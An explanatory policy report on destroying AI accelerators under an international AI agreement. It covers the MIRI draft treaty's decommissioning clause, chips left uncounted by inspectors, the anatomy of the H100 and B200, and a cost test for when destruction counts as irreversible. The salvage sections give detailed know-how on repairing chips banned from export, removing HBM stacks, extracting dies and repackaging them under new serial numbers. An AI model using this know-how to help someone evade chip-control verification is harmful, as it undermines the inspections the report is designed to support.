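# Destroying AI accelerators and confirming that the destruction is permanent

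## Why an AI agreement would destroy chips, and what an accelerator is made of

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, together with the fast memory mounted beside it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example, and Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are others. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of accelerators at a time, and very few factories can make them, so people who want international limits on AI tend to start by finding, counting and monitoring the chips. Some proposals also call for destroying chips under observation. The state or company that holds the chips (the host) destroys them, while people sent by another party or an international body (the inspectors) confirm that the chips were real and that nobody will be able to recover a working part from the remains.

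Little has been written about destroying AI chips and confirming that the destruction is permanent. Much of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as data destruction, chip repair, recycling and arms control, and it applies only partly to accelerators.

### The clause and its missing annex

The fullest draft treaty so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to AI far more capable than people. Article V gives each country 120 days to find its larger groups of AI chips and bring them into declared sites that inspectors can visit. A group counts as larger if it has more computing power, or more accelerator memory, than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each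 country must also give the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), a register of the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Paragraph 7 sets the rule for taking chips off the register. It covers "Broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned AI chips", which "continue to be treated as functional" until the CTB has coordinated the certification of their destruction. It also states that "Parties do not destroy AI chips without oversight." The host may choose "Destruction or rendering permanently inoperable", in either case by methods that the CTB has approved, and submits a destruction certificate afterwards. Nobody may salvage or resell components "unless expressly authorized by the CTB". The only text on the methods themselves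 is a bracketed note that "the details will need to be explained in an Annex", and that annex does not exist.

Broken chips stay on the register and count as working ones because a host could otherwise move working chips out of monitoring by calling them broken. Many broken chips would also be less damaged than they look, since an accelerator with a failed voltage regulator may still have an intact processor. The agreement bans unsupervised destruction for a similar reason. A host that privately shreds 10,000 chips ends up with the same paperwork as one that shreds 9,000 and sells 1,000, and inspectors who arrive later will struggle to tell the two apart.

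The annex's drafters would have to deal with two problems in the wording. First, "rendering permanently inoperable" allows methods that leave the chip in one piece, and inspectors can't tell by eye whether those have worked. Second, paragraph 7 covers AI chips in general, while paragraph 2 lets holdings below the 16-H100 threshold stay outside the declared sites, unmonitored. Read literally, paragraph 7 would require an inspector before a university could throw away three dead H100s. The annex could exempt small lots, but that would give hosts a reason to split large ones.

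Scher and colleagues cite older treaties as precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that each navy had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. These precedents support the idea of witnessed scrapping, but they help less with the method, because an accelerator fits in one hand, exists in millions of copies, and is easier to hide or counterfeit than a battleship.

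### Other reasons to destroy chips

The MIRI draft relies mainly on monitoring, which lets owners keep using their chips for permitted work, and gives destruction a minor, routine role. Scher and colleagues think gathering chips into monitored sites is the only feasible option at present "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles", because today's chips have few security features that would let outsiders check them remotely. Drawing on an earlier estimate, they expect good on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop.

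A blunter agreement would rely mainly on destroying chips. When AI reached an agreed level of capability, the US and China would each destroy a fixed fraction of their chips. This would be easier to verify than limits on how chips are used, because confirming that a working chip does only permitted work requires continuing access and some insight into what it is computing. But both sides would lose whatever else the destroyed chips could have done, including safety research, so a well-run monitoring deal would be better if the parties could get one. The comparison with nuclear arms reduction is also only partly apt, because an old GPU can keep earning money, while a warhead beyond the needs of deterrence earns its owner nothing unless its uranium goes to a power plant.

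Rental prices give an idea of what that work is worth. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, even though newer and more efficient chips have since come out (CNAS 2026). The value of older chips also matters for verified decommissioning, a more modest proposal in which outsiders confirm that the obsolete chips an owner reports as scrapped really are scrap. It aims to keep those chips from smugglers and rogue actors, since chips that are obsolete for the largest developers can still be well worth stealing.

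Destruction by attack differs from destruction carried out under an agreement. In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the US and China each put data centres where the rival can destroy them if the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this arrangement at length. The threat is supposed to deter, and an attacker who carries it out wants to destroy the data centres quickly rather than certify that they were destroyed.

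### The chips that nobody counted

Inspectors at a shredder can confirm what went in, but they can't learn about chips that never arrived. This limits every version of destroying chips under an agreement.

Let *u* be the share of a host's stock that the inspectors have not counted, and *f* the fraction of the counted stock that the host destroys. The counted stock is 1 − *u*, and 1 − *f* of it survives. The uncounted part survives whole. So the share left is

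(1 − *f*)(1 − *u*) + *u*

which rearranges to (1 − *f*) + *fu*. The first term is what the parties meant to leave, and the second is the excess. With *f* at 90% and *u* at 5%, the host keeps 14.5% of its chips instead of 10%. A quicker version of the sum just adds the 5% to the 10% and gets 15%, half as much again as intended. That is slightly too high, because the surviving tenth is a tenth of the counted 95% only.

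| Share of counted chips destroyed | Left if 1.5% uncounted | Left if 5% uncounted | Left if a third uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 34.0% |

Uncounted chips hardly matter when the cut is small, at least in the first two columns, but they are most of what remains after a large one. A host that destroys 99% of its counted stock and has 5% uncounted keeps about six times what the other side expected.

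The columns reflect real disagreements about *u*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips even if each tried as hard as it could to cheat, which leaves 1.5% unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is less reassuring. It estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equaled that of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China legally bought or made the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, so a count based on legal sales and domestic output would have missed more than half as much computing power as it found.

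The same report describes one such gap. According to press reports, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

A third is probably too high as a forecast of *u*. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, many of the smuggled ones are presumably in ordinary data centres, and the Chinese government could find and declare a good part of them if it wanted to. The estimate does show how inaccurate a count based on sellers' records can be. Figures for domestic production are no more reliable, and two published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50%. Chips are also harder to find when a host spreads them across many small sites.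 Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight enforcement proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and identified detecting hidden capacity as the determining sub-problem.

When *u* differs between the parties, the same percentage cut to their counted chips leaves them with different fractions of their original computing power. Forethought puts the split of computing power before the deal in the Plan A scenario at 80% for the US and 8% for China, a ratio of ten to one. Suppose each destroys 90% of what the inspectors counted, but the count missed 1.5% of American computing power and a third of Chinese computing power. The US then keeps 9.1% of the original world total and China keeps 3.2%, a ratio of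 less than three to one. This can happen even if neither government cheats during the destruction.

Monitoring also misses uncounted chips, so they aren't in themselves a reason to prefer it to destruction. But they do weaken the claim that destruction is the easy option. If 5% of chips are uncounted, perfect monitoring of the rest would leave 5% free for forbidden work. Destroying 90% of the counted chips and monitoring none of the remainder would leave 14.5% free, made up of the uncounted 5% and the surviving 9.5%. The advantage of destruction is that it would outlast the agreement, whereas monitored chips would be back in full use within days of a collapse.

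New production can replace the destroyed chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that through October 2025 it had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The conversions in Epoch AI's smuggling report imply that a B200, a Blackwell product, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. If that ratio is typical of Blackwell, the 3 million Blackwell GPUs equal about 7.5 million H100s, and destroying all 4 million Hoppers would have removed only a little over half as much computing power as Blackwell had already added.

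Forethought objects to Plan A because a country that loses its data centres can quickly rebuild them if the chip factories survive. Article VI of the MIRI draft addresses this by requiring production to be monitored from the first fabrication step onwards, and halted wherever monitoring isn't feasible. An agreement that only destroys a fraction of existing chips has no such provision, so its effect lasts only until replacements are made. How long that takes depends on a supply chain already under strain. According to CNAS, company leaders planning to expand consistently name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as their bottleneck.

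### From the die outwards

Destroying an accelerator means destroying particular parts of it, so this section describes its parts, using Nvidia's H100 and B200 as examples. The figures are Nvidia's published ones, except for the printing limit, which applies to chipmaking in general.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 |
| Area of each die | 814 mm² | close to the printing limit of about 858 mm² |
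| Transistors in total | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| HBM stacks in use | 5 | 8 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 to 192 GB, depending on version |

The **die**, at the centre, is the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. The H100's die has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. It is nearly as large as a die can get, because the machines that print circuits expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. Nvidia therefore put two dies side by side in the B200 and joined them with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one processor.

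A die can be useful even if parts of it don't work. The H100's design has 144 copies of its basic computing block, and the version for large servers ships with 132 of them switched on, which lets Nvidia sell dies that came out of the factory with flaws. A die that loses a few blocks in service may also still be usable. This is another reason an agreement shouldn't count a chip as destroyed just because it is described as "broken".

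The **HBM stacks** sit next to the die. Each stack of HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of several thin memory dies bonded on top of one another, with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. A stack covers roughly 10 by 11 millimetres and is less than a millimetre tall. The H100's five stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, which Scher and colleagues use as their memory limit alongside a limit on computing speed. Two eight-GPU H100 servers are exactly at the memory limit and do not have to be declared. A single eight-GPU server with the newer B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes and exceeds the limit on memory alone.

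The die and memory stacks sit on an **interposer**, a thin layer with the fine wiring that connects them. Each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines, which are too many and too closely spaced for an ordinary circuit board. The H100's interposer is a slice of silicon, while the one in Blackwell products is mostly an organic material, with small silicon bridges where the wiring is densest.

Below the interposer is the substrate, a stiff laminate that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a circuit board. Sealed together, the dies, stacks, interposer and substrate form a **package** several centimetres across. Most people call the package a "chip", but the word can also mean a single die. One B200 is a single package containing two processor dies and eight memory stacks, so a host that declares 10,000 B200 "chips" for destruction could mean 10,000 packages or, if it is counting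 processor dies, 5,000. The annex would have to define which unit is being counted.

The package sits on a **module**, a circuit board with voltage regulators and connectors. An H100 module can draw 700 watts. Eight modules typically share a server with ordinary processors, storage drives, network cards and fans. Newer systems are larger. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, fills a rack and links 72 Blackwell packages so closely that they work as a single machine.

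The parts near the middle of an accelerator are the scarce ones. Astral Codex Ten names only TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China as manufacturers of AI processors. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. Joining dies and stacks on an interposer is a specialised process with its own limited capacity. Article VI puts much the same stages under monitoring: fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly.

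The parts further from the processor are ordinary. Many firms make voltage regulators, connectors, heat sinks, power supplies and fans, so a host that loses them can buy more. The switch chips that link accelerators fall between the processor and these ordinary parts, because they are advanced silicon but cannot train a model.

A procedure that wrecks modules but leaves their packages intact would therefore destroy the replaceable part and spare the scarce one. Drilling through the processor die alone would be better, but it could leave up to 80 gigabytes of working HBM on every H100. Destruction counts as irreversible only when recovering a working part costs more than making a new one, and for an accelerator this depends on the dies and the memory stacks.

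## What can be salvaged from a damaged accelerator, and when destruction counts as irreversible

How much damage it takes to destroy an accelerator permanently depends on what a skilled person could still salvage from it. Salvage ranges from moving a module to another server, which takes hand tools and a few minutes, to cutting a bare die out of its package, which takes a laboratory. Repair shops, factories and defence suppliers already do most of this work commercially, so there is decent evidence on methods and some on prices, but almost none on success rates.

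| Salvage route | Main equipment | Damage that rules it out | Evidence from packages with an interposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the module to another server | Hand tools | Damage to the module itself | Yes, ordinary maintenance |
| Replace parts on the module | Soldering station, thermal camera | Dead wiring inside the board, or a power surge that reached the package | Yes, H100s and A100s |
| Move the package to another board | Rework station, soldering oven | Cracked die or substrate, short circuits inside the package | No, gaming cards only |
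| Remove an HBM stack | Rework tools, then a chip-packaging plant | Cracked or overheated stack | Laboratory study only; reported reuse comes from packages apparently made to come apart |
| Extract the bare die | Chemical laboratory, then a chip-packaging plant | A crack through the die | No, mostly older and simpler chips |

### Moving modules and repairing boards

A technician can remove an H100 module from a typical eight-GPU server, clean off the old thermal paste and mount the module in a compatible server. The main risk is bending the connectors. A server with a burnt power supply or a crushed case may therefore still hold eight working accelerators, so destroying servers achieves little unless the modules are destroyed too.

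When a cheap part on the module's board fails, a repairer finds it with a multimeter and a thermal camera, removes it with hot air, and solders on a replacement, which can come from another dead board.

About a dozen small companies in China repair Nvidia accelerators that US rules ban from export to the country, mostly H100s and older A100s, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One company fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month, charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and tests the chips under data-centre conditions in a room that can hold 256 servers. Another repairs up to 200 a month for about 10% of the GPU's original selling price. If an H100 costs about $31,000, based on the 2025 price of 16 of them, a repair costs roughly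 5% to 10% as much as a new one.

The prices and volumes come from anonymous owners, who have some reason to exaggerate. They also don't show a success rate, because nobody has published how many chips the shops gave up on. The shops' customers evidently think repaired chips are worth using, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without the company's support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

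If all dozen companies matched the larger shop, they could repair 72,000 GPUs a year. A host that wanted to repair several hundred thousand GPUs declared destroyed would need much more capacity, but soldering stations are easy to buy, so this is a weak obstacle. The shops also offer to diagnose and repair memory faults. On an H100 the memory is inside the package, so such a repair could mean anything from disabling a bad section to replacing a whole stack. The offer is therefore not evidence that anyone replaces stacks.

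Some electrical damage can't be fixed by repairing the board. Tom's Hardware described a technician's failed attempt to repair an RTX 4090, a gaming card. A transistor had shorted in the circuit that steps 12 volts down for the memory. One memory chip glowed under power, hot spots on the GPU pointed to short circuits inside it, and connections buried in the board had failed. The technician replaced memory and patched connections, but the card still didn't work. If only the board's wiring had failed, the technician could have moved the GPU to another board, but the short circuits in the GPU ruled that out.

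### Moving the package to another board

Solder balls on the underside of a package connect it to the board. To move the package, a worker melts the solder on a rework station, lifts the package off, cleans it, attaches new solder balls ("reballing") and solders it to another board.

Chinese factories do this in volume with gaming cards, which they rebuild to fit into AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a Shenzhen company's production line. Workers test each card and throw out the defective ones. They lift off the GPU and the memory chips, clean and reball them, and mount them on a custom board. Machines place each component to within 15 microns, and nitrogen in the oven keeps the solder from oxidising. Every finished card is then tested for 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000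 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* relays a Financial Times report on another factory, which went from about 1,000 cards in November to more than 4,000 in December.

This work is profitable. Tom's Hardware reports that factories double the memory of an RTX 4090 to 48 gigabytes using a kit, a bare board with a cooler, that costs about $142. Twelve extra memory chips at $24 each bring the total to $430. With the card itself at its list price of $1,599, the builder spends $2,029, and the result sells in China for around $3,320. The technician who demonstrated the conversion took the extra memory from defective cards, so it cost him nothing, and he loaded leaked, modified firmware. Repairers had earlier used modified firmware to disable faulty memory channels, which is how RTX 3090s with 20 gigabytes instead of 24 came onto the market. An accelerator with partly damaged memory may likewise still be useful.

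Inspectors can't get a yield for damaged cards from either production line. The Shenzhen company starts with working cards, so inspectors would learn little about damaged ones even from a 99% success rate there.

It is also unclear how well the method transfers to an H100. On a gaming card, the memory chips sit around the GPU, and the factory has to move each one separately. An H100's memory is inside the package and would move with the processor, saving work. But the package is more delicate, because the heat that melts the solder balls also stresses the much finer joints between the dies and the interposer. The materials inside expand by different amounts, so a large package can warp.

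A salvager also needs a board to move the package to. Suppliers sell custom boards for gaming cards because thousands of buyers want them, but a data-centre module would be harder to copy. It would be easier to take boards from other damaged accelerators. A thousand accelerators with broken boards and a thousand with broken packages could make up to a thousand working ones. A destruction method that hits a different part of each accelerator would therefore leave the host with usable spare parts, even if every accelerator failed when an inspector tested it.

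### Removing an HBM stack

Tiny solder bumps attach an HBM stack to the interposer, and hardened resin fills the gaps between the bumps. A salvager would have to heat the package, remove the stack without cracking its very thin dies, clean and restore thousands of contacts, and test the stack. A packaging plant would then have to mount it on a new interposer beside a processor designed for the same type of memory.

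Buyers in China may already have recovered HBM in quantity. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, traced one route for HBM2E, an older generation of the memory. US rules banned exports of HBM stacks by themselves but allowed chips containing HBM if the chips weren't too powerful. Samsung's distributor CoAsia shipped stacks to Faraday, a chip-design company, which had a packaging firm put them next to a cheap processor die. Faraday sent the packages to China, where buyers could desolder the memory. Patel and his co-authors think the packages used very weak, low-temperature solder so that the stacks would come off easily. A follow-up, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), describes the chips as non-functional. It concludes from CoAsia's revenue, which fell back to normal after SemiAnalysis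 exposed the trade, that the trade has stopped.

If this is right, recovered HBM was valuable enough for several companies to build a business around it. But this is poor evidence that anyone could recover HBM from an H100. These packages may have been easier to take apart, because a package whose processor doesn't need to work may not need a real interposer or much resin. The analysts also only inferred that the solder was weak, and they give no figure for how many stacks survived.

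The best evidence from a real accelerator is TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, a laboratory analysis of a Micron stack with 12 memory layers, extracted from one of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators. TechInsights X-rayed the stack, cut cross-sections and stripped it layer by layer. This shows that a stack can be removed from a modern package in good enough condition to study, but TechInsights had no reason to test whether it could still store data.

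Removing HBM will probably get harder. HBM4E, a coming generation, doubles the number of data connections (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). A salvager would therefore have more contacts to restore. But an agreement in the next few years would mostly deal with chips that already exist.

### Extracting the bare die

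Die extraction is an established business, though mostly for much simpler chips. Customers use it to get parts that are no longer made, or parts that can survive heat that would ruin a plastic package. In *Increased High-Temperature Reliability and Package Hardening of Commercial Integrated Circuits*, Spory describes the process used by his employer, Global Circuit Innovations. Technicians remove the plastic with chemicals and mechanical tools, take the old gold connections off the die's contact pads, replate the pads and bond the die into a new ceramic package. They can also grind the die down to 75 microns and keep it working. Spory calls the process "high-yield" but gives no figure. In a pull test with 16 measurements per group, new wires on replated pads held to an average of 13.3 grams, compared with 7.2 grams for the original connections.

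Putting a die into a new package can cost far less than a redesign. Heale's *Technology Transition Candidate* describes a US Air Force aircraft radio that needed a discontinued amplifier chip. Repackaging a commercial die took 90 days and $10,000, while a redesign would have taken years and cost about $2 million. The Air Force had earlier spent $692,000 on tests showing that the process met military standards. The oil industry has treated more than 150,000 parts this way, and Inknowvation lists an Air Force project to automate the work.

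Even in the die-repackaging trade, extracting a die is often not the first choice. Teledyne HiRel Semiconductors, which sells repackaging, advises that fitting a different packaged part with a pin adapter is much quicker and cheaper than finding, repackaging and requalifying a die.

Spory's chips have contact pads that take individual gold wires, whereas an H100's die lies face down and connects to the interposer through densely packed bumps. Some suppliers have relevant skills. i3 Electronics' *Die Extraction and Reassembly* shows a die after the company removed its solder bumps so that a customer could reuse the die, and Teledyne advertises face-down mounting, resin filling and die stacking at a plant in Tennessee. But none of these accounts describes a large processor being removed from an interposer and working again. The salvager would also need a new interposer that matched the die's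 bumps exactly, memory to mount beside the die, and time on a packaging line.

A crack through the die would normally make the chip unsalvageable. Smaller damage might not, because an H100 can run with some of its computing blocks switched off, and a salvager could accept a slower chip.

A die in a new package also has new markings. Spory and i3 Electronics both list counterfeit detection among the benefits of extraction, since opening a package exposes what is inside. But under an agreement, someone could move a die from an officially destroyed accelerator into a package with a different serial number, and an inspector could not tell from the label.

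### Why anyone would try

Memory is the most tempting part to salvage for a country that can't buy it freely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at about eight stacks each. In September 2025 they expected this supply to run out by the end of the year. They forecast that CXMT, the main Chinese maker of HBM, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. They thought China's chip factories could have supported more than 5 million accelerators with unlimited memory.

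A million H100s contain 5 million HBM stacks, two and a half times CXMT's forecast output for the year. The stacks couldn't simply be installed in an Ascend, because a processor has to be designed for a particular generation of HBM, but a state with enough stacks could design one that uses them.

The price of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM derives, has risen too. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that it rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because manufacturers were shifting production to HBM. Demand for memory also extends to gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* reports an asking price of about $13,200 for a prototype with four times the card's normal memory.

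Traders told Reuters that a server with eight B200s costs more than 3 million yuan in China, or about $52,000 per GPU at the report's exchange rate, including each GPU's share of the server. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling volume suggests that many buyers pay such prices, and a salvager could sell complete accelerators to the same buyers.

### From "essentially irreversible" to a cost test

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of destruction is a useful place to start. *A. Declarations*, part of the verification annex published by the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, defines it as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way to a form unsuitable for production of chemical weapons". The process must also make munitions and other devices permanently unusable as such. Each state chooses its own method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn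 them in open pits.

The convention doesn't define "essentially irreversible" any further. Walker (2024), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, draws on 35 years in the British foreign ministry's arms control unit to explain what the negotiators probably meant. A chemist could in some cases recover the arsenic from the waste of destroyed lewisite, a chemical weapon, and make the weapon again, but it would be "easier to start afresh". Walker applies similar reasoning to the metal of a bomb casing, which a factory could in principle recast.

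A working die or memory stack salvaged from a damaged accelerator is a concern because it lets the salvager skip the stages of production that are hardest to get access to. Reusing gold or silicon from shredded chips in new ones is not a concern, since making a chip from raw silicon means starting production from the beginning.

"Easier" can become a comparison of costs. Let *C* be the cost of one salvage attempt, *y* the share of attempts that produce a working part, and *P* the price of getting the same part another way. On average a salvager needs 1/*y* attempts for each success, so destruction is irreversible when

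*C* / *y* > *P*

Equivalently, the yield has to be below the break-even yield, *C*/*P*. For a state that can buy parts freely, *P* is the price of a new part. For a state cut off from supply, *P* is the price of a smuggled part, or the part's value in an accelerator that the state couldn't complete without it.

If it cost $3,000 to extract a processor die from an H100, clean it, add new bumps and test it, and one attempt in five worked, each recovered die would cost $15,000 on average. If a buyer with access to the factory could get a new die for $300, that buyer would lose money on salvage even if every attempt succeeded, because each recovered die would still cost $3,000.

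The calculation changes if the same damaged accelerator belongs to a state that can only buy smuggled ones, at $31,000 each. If the memory, interposer, assembly and board cost the state $10,000, a working die is worth up to $21,000 to it. Salvaging one for $15,000 is therefore worthwhile, and the state would break even at a yield of only 14%. The damage is reversible for this state, although it was irreversible by a wide margin for the first owner.

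An HBM stack is cheaper to buy and, we assume, to remove. If each attempt costs $150 and 60% of attempts succeed, a recovered stack costs $250. Salvage isn't worthwhile when a new stack costs $200. If that price rises by 50%, as the price of DRAM did in a single quarter, a new stack costs $300 and salvage becomes profitable, even though the damage is the same.

A memory stack is worth far more than its list price to a state that has plenty of processor dies but no memory. An H20, the weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, cost about $17,000 as part of an eight-GPU server at the prices Reuters reported. If a domestic accelerator is worth the same, needs eight stacks and costs $5,000 without them, each stack is worth up to $1,500.

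| Part and buyer | Price or value of the part | Cost per attempt | Break-even yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die, buyer with factory access | $300 | $3,000 | None, salvage always loses money |
| Die, state cut off from supply | $21,000 | $3,000 | 14% |
| HBM stack, before the price rise | $200 | $150 | 75% |
| HBM stack, after the price rise | $300 | $150 | 50% |
| HBM stack, state with idle processor dies | $1,500 | $150 | 10% |

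The salvage costs, yields and factory prices are assumptions chosen to show the method, and the real figures could be several times higher or lower. A more reliable conclusion is that the permitted yield falls as a part gets scarcer, so the method of destruction has to be more thorough.

### Setting the standard

Limits on production, like those in the MIRI draft, would make chips scarcer, and a successful crackdown on smuggling would also raise street prices. The annex should therefore use a price close to the highest that a cut-off buyer might pay while the agreement lasts, rather than the price on the day of signing.

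Even a host that can buy chips legally might pay the higher price for an accelerator rebuilt from parts that inspectors had certified as destroyed. Legally bought chips would be registered and monitored, so an accelerator missing from the register would be worth more to a host planning forbidden work.

The cost of each salvage attempt can also be misleading, because it depends on how many wrecks share the set-up cost. A salvage line that costs $50 million to build adds $50,000 to each attempt if it handles 1,000 wrecks, which would deter almost anyone, but only $50 if it handles a million. An agreement to destroy chips in large numbers should therefore ignore the set-up cost and count only what each further attempt costs. It should also count the wrecks as free, because the host already owns them.

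The test has to apply to the best-preserved pieces in the residue, because average yield can make salvage look more expensive than it is. Suppose a machine ruins 95% of dies completely but leaves 5% in good enough condition for four extraction attempts in five to succeed. The average yield is 4%, so at $3,000 per attempt a working die seems to cost $75,000. But a salvager who can identify the good dies with a $20 inspection would spend $400 to find each candidate and $3,000 to extract it. Allowing for the one failure in five, a working die costs $4,250. Shredding mainly controls the size of the best-preserved pieces.

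Nobody publishes yields, so the parties would have to measure them. They could damage a batch of accelerators with the proposed method, give the remains to a skilled laboratory and offer it a bonus for each working part it recovers. If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true yield is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. About 30 failures in a row would put the yield for HBM stacks below the 10% break-even level in the table. A thousand would put it below 0.3%, so each recovered stack would cost at least $50,000. The larger trial would use up 200 H100s that were due for destruction anyway and, on the same assumptions, cost about $150,000 in laboratory work.

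The trial's result depends on the laboratory's skill at salvage. A state with its own packaging industry might recover more, and techniques improve while the residue is in storage. Both are reasons to require a wide margin between the trial's yield and the break-even yield, and to melt down or otherwise dispose of any residue whose yield comes close to break-even.

Before signing, the parties should agree on numerical criteria for when a damaged accelerator is no longer usable. Walker recalls that the chemical weapons negotiators put off the apparently simple job of setting criteria for whether an old, rusting shell was still usable. The responsible commission never agreed on any, and the inspectors ended up working with criteria that a few member states had supplied. Far more money would depend on the criteria for accelerators.

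## Shredding, crushing and grinding

Recyclers, data centres and intelligence agencies break up electronics by machine every day, so the equipment for destroying accelerators already exists, and inspectors can watch it run. The machines differ in the largest piece they let through, and therefore in whether a die or HBM stack could come out still working.

### What each machine leaves behind

A hydraulic press pushes a ram or a wedge into the hardware. Small presses for hard drives bend or pierce the disks inside. Silicon is brittle and cracks when it bends, but it withstands high, even pressure, so a flat plate pressing on a flat package might leave the die whole. A ridged plate would do more damage. Either way, the accelerator comes out in one piece with any cracks hidden inside the package, so inspectors would need X-rays or electrical tests to find which parts broke. According to an older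 US National Security Agency (NSA) list of hard-drive crushers, quoted by SEM, which sells competing shredders, these machines on their own "do not sanitize" magnetic or solid-state devices. The NSA allowed their use without demagnetising the drive first only in extreme emergencies.

A 10 mm hole drilled or punched through the middle of an H100's processor die removes less than a tenth of its area. It would almost certainly ruin the die, because it cuts wiring and power lines that the rest of the circuit needs, and cracks spread from the hole's edge. To ruin the memory as well, an operator would have to drill or punch through every HBM stack, making at least six holes in total for an H100 and ten for a B200.

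A shear shredder has slow, powerful shafts fitted with interlocking hooked discs. The discs cut hardware into strips about as wide as a disc, often several centimetres in a recycling machine. The strips can be any length unless the machine also has a screen. Since a package is only several centimetres across, one strip could contain much of it, including whole HBM stacks.

A hammer mill spins heavy hammers that smash the material until the pieces are small enough to fall through a grate. Impact works well on silicon, which shatters more readily than the copper and glass fibre around it. But a hammer mill also knocks components off circuit boards, which is one reason recyclers like it, and a small component that comes loose can fall through the grate before it is hit again.

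In a disintegrator, rotating knives pass close to fixed ones, and a screen underneath holds the material back until it is small enough to fall through. It is the only one of these designs built to keep fragments below a maximum size. Grinders reduce material to powder, but they usually need another machine to shred it first.

Before any of this, workers have to remove the accelerators' heat sinks, whose thick metal wears out knives, and any batteries, which can catch fire. They could also melt the solder and lift the packages off their boards, which would leave the disintegrator far less material to cut. But salvagers would want loose, undamaged packages, so this step makes sense only if the packages go straight into the machine in front of inspectors.

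### Rules written to protect data

No official body has published a maximum fragment size for destroying processors. The existing limits apply to hardware that stores data and are meant to stop anyone from reading the data.

The best-known limit on particle size is the NSA's 2 mm. Its *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) required operators to disintegrate solid-state devices, which store data without moving parts, into particles with a nominal edge length of 2 mm. The current edition, *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), no longer gives a particle size for these devices. Operators must either use a machine from the NSA's list of evaluated products, which the agency updates every quarter, or burn the device at more than 500 °C. The manual still sets sizes for some other materials, such as 2 mm for magnetic tape and 5 mm for paper.

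The NSA's rule for clearing data doesn't require the operator to destroy every kind of memory. The NSA accepts that DRAM and SRAM, which need power to hold their contents, are clean within 60 minutes of losing it. HBM is a form of DRAM, and the fast memory inside a processor die is SRAM. An H100 that has been unplugged for an hour therefore satisfies the rule, except for any memory on its module that keeps data without power, and it will work normally when plugged back in.

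The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the guidance for US civilian agencies, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. In a July 2025 draft of its second revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) distinguish shredding, which cuts or tears the hardware into small particles, from pulverizing, which reduces it to powder or dust. They warn that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a device may damage only part of it. They also advise against shredding and pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data, because storage devices keep getting denser and their materials harder. A 2 mm fragment of modern flash memory can hold gigabytes.

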